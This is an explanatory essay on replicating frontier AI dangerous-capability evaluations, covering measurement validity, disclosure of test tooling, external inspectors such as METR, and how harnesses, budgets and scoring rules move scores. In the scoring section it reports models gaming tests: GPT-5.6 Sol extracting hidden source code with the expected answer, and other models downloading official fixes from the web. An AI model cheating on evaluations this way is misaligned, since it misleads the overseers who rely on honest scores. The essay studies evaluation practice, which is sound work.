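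Replicators inherit these gaps. *Construct validity and the validity of replication studies* (Flake, Davidson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the instruments used in 100 original psychology studies and their replications. Scales in the original studies often had little or no evidence of validity. In Flake's account of the review, one replication team used the wrong wording for some questions because the original wording was unclear. Replicators also used 40 translated scales, only 8 of which were existing translations. Only 16 of the 100 replication reports mentioned a problem or concern with measurement.

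### One test of aggression, many scores

The Competitive Reaction Time Task, a common laboratory test of aggression, shows how an undisclosed scoring rule can decide a result. Participants play a speed game against what they believe is another person, and the winner of each round gets to punish the loser with a blast of noise. The opponent is actually a program that determines who wins and how loud its own blasts are. Researchers treat the volume and duration participants choose for their blasts as measures of aggression.

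Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, found at least 13 ways of turning these choices into a score. Some researchers averaged the volume over all rounds, others used only the first round, and others multiplied volume by duration, or by the square root or logarithm of duration. Flake and Fried report that by 2019 the count had passed 150 scoring methods in 130 publications.

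Elson and colleagues applied the published methods to data from three of their own experiments. In one, 84 people played either a violent version of a shooting game or a version with a toy gun, then completed 25 rounds of the noise task. Those who played the violent version chose very loud blasts more often (p < 0.001), which suggests more aggression. They also chose very quiet blasts more often (p = 0.002), which suggests less. These tendencies largely cancelled out, so average volume did not differ significantly. A researcher could use this experiment to report that violent games increase aggression, reduce it or leave it unchanged, depending on the method used.

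Having many scores to choose from also makes false positives more likely. If 13 scores were independent and there was no real effect, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. The scores are correlated, so the true chance is lower, but still above the nominal 5%.

In one of the experiments, the imaginary opponent's settings in the previous round explained about a third of the variation in what participants chose. Research groups have programmed the opponent differently, so a replicator who copies the instructions but not the program is running a different test. Replicating an evaluation without its original harness poses the same problem, because what the harness sends back to the model after each command affects what the model does next.

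*The competitive reaction time task* (2019), a reply to such criticism, argues that the task's flexibility is a strength because its many versions let researchers test a wide range of hypotheses. Elson and colleagues accept that researchers may have good reasons to adapt the task, but object that authors often don't explain why they chose a particular score, and sometimes seem to have chosen it after collecting the data.

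A direct replicator can solve the problem of missing materials by obtaining the exact program and scoring rule. A conceptual replicator has a harder problem if, for example, a paper reports only that a violent game raised "aggression", because the score could reflect general hostility, occasional outbursts or retaliation against a loud opponent. If a new task measured general hostility and showed no effect, no one could tell whether the result contradicted the paper or the task measured something else. An outsider who knows only that a model "took over a network" in 30% of attempts has the same problem, because success might have required full administrator control or just one stolen file.

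### When the written method is not enough

Laboratory biologists have recorded in unusual detail how missing protocols hinder replication. From 2013 to 2020, a team in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, report that none of the experiments was described fully enough for the team to write a protocol without asking the original authors. The team needed moderate to extreme clarification for about half of them.

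The replication team depended on the original authors, who were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments and unhelpful or silent for 32%. The team asked for cell lines, antibodies or other key materials for 136 experiments, and authors were willing to share them for 94. Once laboratory work began, two-thirds of the reviewed protocols needed changes, and the team could make only 41% of those changes. It completed 50 experiments, about a quarter of those planned.

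Some of the gaps were small but affected the outcome measure. One paper on a cancer drug tested in mice did not explain how the researchers had decided which areas of a stained tissue sample counted as positive, so the replicators had to work out their own rule. That rule corresponds to the scorer in an AI evaluation, and two reasonable versions could give different results from the same tissue.

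Missing data also made it harder to choose a sample size, which depends on how large the original effect was and how much the measurements varied. Authors shared no data for 68% of the experiments, so the team sometimes estimated these figures from the height of the bars in a published graph. Similarly, an AI tester deciding how many attempts to run needs to know whether a 30% success rate came from ten attempts or 500.

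The project's completion rate doesn't predict the rate for AI, because biology experiments depend on living materials and software does not. A developer can copy a virtual machine exactly and send it to someone else in minutes. But if the developer won't share it, a short written description can leave as many gaps as a biologist's methods section.

### Tests that are private on purpose

Some psychological tests are justifiably kept private, because people who had studied the answers would score too high. The publisher of the Wechsler intelligence scales, for instance, sells them only to qualified professionals and restricts reproduction of the questions. AI developers keep tasks out of training data for the same reason.

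The public can't buy the Wechsler test, but qualified psychologists can, so direct replication is still possible. The test comes with a manual for giving and scoring it, and an original author needs only to name the edition and report any departures from the manual. A journal that requires authors to share their materials can accept directions for buying a commercial test instead. Replicators have to pay, and they may find that a new edition has replaced the one they need. A developer could also allow direct replication without making its tasks public by licensing them to vetted testers.

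SCORE's headline results do not separate licensed tests from free ones, so they can't show how much licensing hinders replicators. For private data, Miske and colleagues suggest that authors explain how they got permission to use them, so that others can follow the same steps. Where the raw data must stay private, authors can release their code and a processed dataset. For the network test, this dataset could be a table listing each attempt, the network, the outcome and any crash. Outsiders could then recompute the 30%, though they would have to trust the developer about which attempts had succeeded.

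### Failures with the materials in hand

Sceptics of disclosure can point out that replications often fail even when replicators have the original materials. For SCORE's replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested claims from 164 papers on new data. They used original materials where these were relevant and available, had each plan reviewed in advance, and mostly used samples large enough to detect the original effect. They found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 49.3% of the papers. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications.

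The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 criteria. Tyner and colleagues also expected some of the shrinkage, because they had selected only positive findings, which tend to include results inflated by chance. A developer's best score from several harnesses is likely to drop on a rerun for the same reason.

Similarly, only 15 of 28 well-known findings replicated in *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), even though experts had reviewed the protocols in advance and the project tested 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. The study of smiling is an even clearer case, because its original author supplied the materials and the effect still nearly disappeared.

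These results show that disclosure isn't sufficient for a successful replication, but not whether it helps, because neither project compared replications that had the original materials with similar ones that lacked them. The closest evidence, on measurement quality, comes from *Assessing Reliable and Valid Measurement as a Prerequisite for Informative Replications*, which covers 77 instruments in 56 replications from the Many Labs projects. Questionable measurement practices in the replications were associated with lower success rates, while the reliability of the original instruments did not predict success. The association may not be causal, since an effect that is hard to measure may also be hard to replicate.

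Sharing materials makes a failed replication easier to interpret. After the smiling study failed to replicate, Strack objected to the cameras, and other researchers could then test whether cameras mattered. If the 17 laboratories had guessed at the cartoons, the rating scale and the instructions, Strack could have blamed any of these, and nobody could have checked them all.

Even complete materials may not measure what they are meant to measure. *Measurement practices in large-scale replications* (Shaw, Cloos and colleagues, 2020) examined the instruments in Many Labs 2. According to Flake and Fried, 34 of the 43 item-based scales appeared to be ad hoc creations of the original authors, who had used them without evidence of validity. The replicators had the exact questions but often had little evidence of what the answers measured. A developer could likewise publish every file of its network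 test without establishing whether success on it indicates an ability to attack real companies.

Replicators who reuse the original materials can also repeat the original study's mistakes. Tyner and colleagues warn that two studies may share a faulty measure and so agree on a result that both misinterpret. If the developer's network has an unlocked folder containing the answer, an outsider who reruns the test may well get 30% again, and both figures will overstate what the model can do. Outsiders therefore have a reason to build their own tests even when a developer releases everything.

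## Finding out what the developer discloses and who may inspect the rest

Before building anything, an outsider should find out which parts of the tooling the developer has published and who, if anyone, has examined the rest. A direct replication is possible if the published parts are enough to rerun the original test. Otherwise, the credibility of the developer's figure depends on the credibility of the people who have examined the unpublished parts.

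### What a direct replication needs

A direct replication of the simulated-network test needs the model version, all the tooling and a list of the safeguards active during testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes the closest thing to a shared standard for reporting these details, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its checklist covers benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) for chemical and biological abilities, though McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, who wrote the paper, think it would be fairly easy to extend to cyber attack and AI research.

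| Part | What a direct replicator needs | What STREAM asks the model report to state |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Access to the same weights at the same settings | The exact version or versions tested |
| Tasks | The files for every task and its environment | The number and type of items, and one example with a response |
| Harness | Prompts, tools and control code | The elicitation techniques, in sufficient detail |
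| Budget | Limits on tokens, attempts, time and money | The number of runs, but no separate question about the other limits |
| Scorer | The program or marking guide, and the rules for human review | The scoring method, where the criteria came from, and how people or models applied them |
| Analysis code | The script, including its rules for exclusions | Summary statistics and their uncertainty, but not the code |
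| Safeguards | A list of those active, and a way to match them | Which safeguards were active, and any changes to elicitation |

Under STREAM, developers only have to describe these parts, so a report could meet every criterion and still leave the outsider to rebuild the ten networks from that description. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly detailed report may not make replication possible if the results depend on private models, scaffolding or evaluations. The criteria also apply only to the reporting, so a poor test can get full marks if the developer describes it well.

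The table is still useful as a list of requests. If the model report gives only the model's name, the 30% and two paragraphs about the network, the outsider can ask for each missing item separately, because a developer that refuses to send the attack tasks may be willing to say how many attempts it ran and how it counted crashes.

### What three model reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two analysts independently scored each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three authors then settled disagreements, and the companies could object.

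For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports partly satisfied the criterion, and for eight, at least one fully satisfied it. These totals count the best example of each practice, so they overstate how well any single report did. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for a set of long biological-risk questions. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. Each company also left out details that another included. For example, all three used versions of the same virology test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals without human expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the expert scores without the intervals.

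None of the reports met the other seven criteria even partly. Three of these omissions matter most for replication:

- No report gave full details of elicitation, so nobody could rebuild the harness with confidence.
- No report printed an example question. Anthropic described one private test only as 33 questions on biological weapons and steps in making them. Readers couldn't tell whether it required a model to recall facts or to plan, so a conceptual replicator would not know which construct to test.
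- No report said what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. An outsider with a contrary result would have to argue about whether it counts.

Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were detailed. Some other companies had published no report for their main model, or too little to compare. All three came out before STREAM, so they show what developers did without a checklist.

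More recent evidence is less systematic, but it doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100. No major developer had adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 the most cooperative case so far, but even its risk report had key sections redacted.

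### Which parts do the reasons for secrecy cover?

Developers give three main reasons for withholding tooling: releasing it could help people misuse a model, spoil the test for future models, or help competitors. Each is a good reason to withhold some of the seven parts, but not all of them.

The risk of misuse is clearest for tasks and answers about weapons, and for a harness that carries out real attacks. Details of safeguards can also carry this risk, since they could help an attacker bypass the safeguards. The number of tasks, the token limit and the script that calculates the success rate carry hardly any.

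Withholding a single part of a harness can prevent readers from replicating a result. In 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, by Fang, Bindu, Gupta and Kang, reported that an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 publicly known software flaws when given their published descriptions. The harness took only 91 lines of code. The researchers withheld the prompt for ethical reasons and offered it on request, so readers couldn't judge from the paper how much the prompt had contributed. In 2025 some of the same researchers helped build CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of 40 critical flaws in web applications, on which the best agents exploited at most 13%. The flaws and the harnesses differed, so the lower figure doesn't refute the higher one. The obvious way to investigate the gap would have been to run the 2024 agent on the 2025 flaws, but a reader without the prompt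 couldn't do that.

The risk of spoiling the test, usually called contamination, is a reason to withhold tasks and answers, as well as records of successful attempts, which contain the answers. It isn't a reason to withhold the budget or the analysis code, and it justifies withholding the harness only if the prompts give away solutions. It also doesn't rule out publishing a single example. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one question would keep most of the benefit of a private benchmark while giving readers a much better idea of what it tests. If the question is hazardous, the developer can black out part of it.

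Trade secrecy is the hardest reason to assess, because outsiders can't see what a competitor would gain. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes information on computing power and training as commercially sensitive. A harness that took months to build could plausibly qualify too, but a rule for counting crashed attempts could not, and it is hard to see how knowing the limit on attempts would help a competitor.

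For the 30% figure, the developer could safely publish the exact model version, the number of networks and attempts, the token limit, the counting rules and a general list of active safeguards. Outsiders still could not run a direct replication, but they would know what the percentage means and could run their own test with a comparable number of attempts and tokens.

Some details will still be too sensitive to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show these to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's statement in the model report. If a developer had withheld a detail as sensitive, Reed and colleagues likewise counted it as reported in their audit when a third party had vouched for it.

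### Weaker claims when nobody may look

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the strength of a claim should depend on who can examine its basis. They set out three tiers of disclosure for papers that claim a model is safe enough or below some threshold of danger and are submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The proposal would not cover developers' own model reports, but readers can apply the same reasoning to them.

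| Tier | Who can examine the tooling | What the evidence can support | In the network example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | An ordinary empirical claim at full strength | The developer publishes the networks, harness and scorer, and anyone can rerun the test |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors. The public gets a summary and the reasons for redactions | A strong but qualified claim | Auditors examine the test, and the developer publishes the 30% with a statement of what they saw |
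| Restricted | Nobody outside | Context or description only | The developer may mention the test, but may not cite it as evidence that the model is safe to release |

Authors would have to list each safety claim and the tier they want for it, and reviewers could challenge the choice. This guards against a developer calling material too dangerous to share when sharing it is merely inconvenient.

The scheme is strictest where the danger may be greatest. Vishwarupe and colleagues' example for the restricted tier is a working harness for testing whether a model helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the scheme, a developer that shows this harness to nobody else, even for good reason, could not claim that its test puts the model below the threshold. That seems harsh but correct. A below-threshold claim depends on how hard the developer searched for a harness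 that works, and readers have only the developer's word for that if nobody else has seen the search.

Withholding the harness weakens existence claims less, because outsiders can often check the model's output without seeing the harness. The tiers also grade only the developer's evidence. An outsider who tests the same claim with published tooling adds public-tier evidence, whatever the developer withholds.

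### How much an inspector can see

"Independent evaluators had access" can mean anything from a few days with a chat window to months inside the company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three aspects of access: access to the model, access to information about it, and time. It combines the first two into three levels.

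1. At AL1, evaluators can send the model requests and read its replies (black-box access), with minimal information about how the developer built or tested it.
2. At AL2, they also see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and get substantial information.
3. At AL3, they can examine all the internals and fine-tune the model (white-box access), and get comprehensive information.

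These levels don't exactly match what a replicator needs. To rerun the network test, an outsider needs the developer's tasks, harness and scorer, but only black-box access to the model. Full access to the weights would help little without the tasks. But testing a below-threshold claim that has to hold after fine-tuning requires AL3, because the outsider has to fine-tune the model.

Time is often the tightest limit. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and contrast this with assessments of more than 20 working days. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they will struggle to build new ones, fix them and run them again.

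More access also means more people who could leak something. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this with the confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms that other industries use. But METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

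The law mostly lets developers decide what to disclose and who may inspect the rest. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match AL1, AL2 and AL3 to those three phrases, but the Code doesn't define the phrases in practical terms. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to say how far third parties took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. Neither the Code nor SB 53 gives the public a right to the tooling.

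### Inspectors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two developers voluntarily went further. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

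OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The companies still choose their inspectors. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially, but even an evaluator who meets that standard depends on the company for access.

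### What METR saw and what readers can't check

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's safety documents for a year before the October announcement, and those reviews show what inspection can achieve. In May 2026, METR published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR had seen non-public material as well as the report, and judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response (METR, 2026).

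The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dealt with misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

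Their agreement therefore rests largely on a claim that capability is below a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument with a similar claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The reviewers had a fuller account of the evidence for this than the public did, but they ran no tests for the review. Still, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

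METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's methods. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

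METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, to AI, also with substantial uncertainty.

One basis for the estimate was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025 this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other defensible analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

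Readers can weigh these numbers, but not most of the evidence behind the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and the report included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

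Redactions on this scale are avoidable. In spring 2026, METR assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But more access tends to leave a wider gap between what inspectors know and what they can publish. The October reviewers read one document and Anthropic cut nothing from their review, while the November team saw far more but could not publish most of its best evidence.

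The gap matters because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Another team with the same material might have reached a different figure.

Even so, the inspection revealed something that no outside test could have. Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under 2 and called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible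 that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December but acknowledged that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that commercial sensitivity can justify withholding material from publication, but not from a committee that would read it in private. This is the distinction between the controlled and restricted tiers, and Byrne has the stronger argument unless Anthropic has reason to expect a leak.

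### Why inspection is not replication

Direct and conceptual replication both produce new data. An inspector who reads a report, interviews the staff and studies old results examines the original evidence more closely than the public can, but runs no new test. If the developer's network contains an unlocked folder with the answer in it, an inspector who reads the records of the attempts may notice, but one who reads only the internal write-up will probably miss it and confirm, in good faith, a 30% success rate that overstates the model's ability.

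Inspectors can do more than read a developer's results. METR's staff came close to a reproduction when they re-estimated the growth of Anthropic's index from internal data. METR also runs its own tests on models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If a developer writes only that "METR reviewed our evaluation" in a model report, the outsider should find out whether METR read the results, recounted them, reran the test or designed its own.

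Inspection is better than replication at exposing selective reporting. If a developer tried four harnesses and published only the second-best score, rerunning the published test would not reveal the other three scores, but an inspector with access to internal records could find them. The inspector could also check whether the developer's private conclusions match its public ones.

The drawback is that readers must trust the inspector as well as the developer, and usually can't check either. When Anthropic announced METR's access, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Readers can also easily count one inspection several times. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's November findings led many people to expect faster progress. Those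 findings rest on a single inspection of evidence that almost nobody else has seen, however many people repeat or act on them.

### Running a test without seeing it

Some technical tools might let an outsider rerun a private test without learning what is in it. A *secure enclave* is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. Its processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the exact program that ran there. The developer could put the network test into an enclave. The outsider could then choose how many attempts to run and would receive only the scores and the attestation. Another tool, the *zero-knowledge proof*, shows mathematically that a computation gave a stated result without revealing the data that went into it.

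Neither tool is ready for routine use on large models. Charnock and colleagues say such methods probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate. Enclaves, for instance, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

The other limitation, which better engineering would not remove, is that an attestation is evidence of how the score was computed, not of what it means. It could show that the same program ran on the same model version and counted 15 successes in 50 attempts. If that program included the unlocked folder, the outsider would receive a correctly signed score of 30% and have no way of finding the folder.

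## Estimating how far the harness moves the score

An outsider who can't get the developer's harness has to write a different one, and the value of the result depends on how much changing the harness changes scores. Suppose the developer's model took over the simulated network in 30% of attempts on the developer's harness but only 12% on an outsider's, over enough attempts to rule out chance. If a new harness usually moves scores by two or three points, one of the figures is probably wrong. If it often moves them by 20 points, the outsider can learn little from the gap about whether the developer's figure is right, and could have learned little from a matching 30%.

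Researchers have measured the harness's effect on scores in two ways. Some change one part of the setup and hold the rest fixed, which shows which parts an outsider most needs to match. Others run several models through several complete harnesses, which shows how large an error to expect when much of the setup differs.

### Context management and tools

Compaction, which condenses the older part of a long record, improved GPT-5.5's results on OpenAI's cyber ranges. OpenAI concludes that a harness without compaction would understate what some models can do.

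*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) measured such effects using a harness built so that its parts could be switched off one at a time. In one set of tasks, models worked through hospital and insurance websites, for example to resolve a denied claim. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, completed 44% of these tasks when the harness summarized older material and about 5% when it did not. Without summaries, the record of the run exceeded the input limit in 67 of 72 runs. On short calculation tasks, summarizing made almost no difference.

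Wang and colleagues set the input limit low so that summaries would matter. In off-the-shelf harnesses that used the models' full input windows, only 2–5% of runs involved summarizing. An outsider who knows roughly how long the developer's runs were can therefore tell whether summarizing is likely to matter.

The score also depends on which tools the harness provides and how it presents them. Wang and colleagues hid the tools behind a search function, so the model had to find each tool and then call it through a separate command. Qwen kept calling tools directly by name, which the harness rejected. Its score on the calculation tasks stayed the same, but it used three times as many tokens, and its score on questions about long patient histories fell by 14 points. Removing a planning tool lowered another model's score on the website tasks by 18 points but didn't change Qwen's.

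Security researchers found early on that the harness can affect scores. In 2024, Google's Project Naptime raised scores on a test where models had looked weak. More recently, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares models across public tests, switched to Claude Code as the harness for CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. According to OpenAI, both the scores and the costs changed.

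### Budget and retries

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million on a simulated corporate network. OpenAI reports that performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. In a separate analysis of cyber tasks, AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when given larger budgets.

The gain from a larger token budget depends heavily on the test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by AISI researchers, compared commonly used budgets with larger ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, going from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. On a set of security puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

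Retries within a run can matter as much as tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* also let models submit further answers after their first, which raised scores by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. On the exam, the gain was 25.2 points with feedback from the harness on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 without it. Someone attacking a network often gets such feedback automatically, because a stolen password either works or fails. A harness that allows only one submission, without feedback, may therefore understate the danger.

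### Scoring rules

Evaluators can get very different percentages from the same runs. In its model report for GPT-5.5, OpenAI counts a cyber range as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, so the model passed 14 of 15, or 93%. The report also quotes AISI's results on expert-level cyber tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% with one attempt and 90.5% with five.

The counting rule can also affect comparisons between models. Irregular, a security company, gave GPT-5.5 and its predecessor GPT-5.4 the same 11 long attack challenges. GPT-5.5 solved seven at least once and GPT-5.4 solved five, so the newer model looks moderately better by that count. But GPT-5.5's average success rate per attempt was 26%, almost three times GPT-5.4's 9%.

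Whether to accept a success at all can matter even more, as METR's *time horizons* show. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the remaining tasks, it relies on estimates.
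2. Staff try the model on a small development set, choose a suitable harness and fix spurious failures.
3. They run the model six times on each task in a larger test set.
4. Software and staff flag possible reward hacking, and several reviewers decide which runs to rescore.
5. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from task length and reads off where it crosses 50%.

If task length enters on a logarithmic scale, the curve has this form:

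P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the predicted success rate is 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

Step 4 cut METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6. Cheating was a bigger problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which in one task extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. METR (2026) put its horizon at 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if cheating counts as failure, and beyond 270 hours if it counts as success. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, as R&D World reports. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, and its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

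Analysis code causes smaller shifts. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, and earlier models' fell by less.

### Computing infrastructure

Evaluators also need software to set up the test machines, start the runs and collect the results. METR used its own system, Vivaria, until the Time Horizon 1.1 release, when it switched to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. METR (2026) ran five models on the old tasks with both systems.

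| Model | 50% horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | With Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

The order of the models stayed the same. In a task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, and METR suspects that the prompts and control logic used there suited them slightly better. On the new set of tasks, three models, including those two, had nearly the same horizons with both systems.

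Changing the tasks had a larger effect. Time Horizon 1.1 also expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and METR attributes most of the changes in its published estimates to the tasks and to random variation between runs. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. If replicators write new tasks as well as a new harness, both changes are likely to affect their results.

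Small technical mismatches can also turn successes into failures. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes two harnesses in which the model and the scorer used different copies of Node, a common programming tool. In 13 attempts, the model rebuilt a component with its own copy, and the scorer then crashed. Internet access can inflate scores. Liu and Han (2026) found in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that, in early runs of a coding test, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from the web in 71% of attempts. They discarded those runs and cut off the network.

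### A simple model of a score

These separate effects don't yet show which of a developer's claims an outsider can check with a different harness. A simple equation helps:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + noise

The model effect is how much better or worse a model does than the average model, across all harnesses. The harness effect is how much a harness raises or lowers scores, across all models. The interaction is whatever is left over for a particular pairing after those two effects, such as when a model does unusually badly with one harness because it can't use that harness's tools. Noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same pairing.

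If two models use the same harness, the harness effect cancels out of the difference between their scores, which then depends only on the model effects, the interaction and the noise. If one model uses two harnesses, the model effect cancels out, but the harness effect remains.

The table below applies this to three invented models from one developer, A (the oldest), B and C (the newest). The outsider's harness is worse and lowers scores by 15 points on average. In the column with a small interaction, the pairing of model and harness adds 2, −2 and 0 points for A, B and C. With a large interaction, it adds 10, 5 and −15. The scores leave out noise.

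| | Developer's harness | Outsider's, no interaction | Outsider's, small interaction | Outsider's, large interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 5% | 7% | 15% |
| Model B | 35% | 20% | 18% | 25% |
| Model C | 50% | 35% | 35% | 20% |
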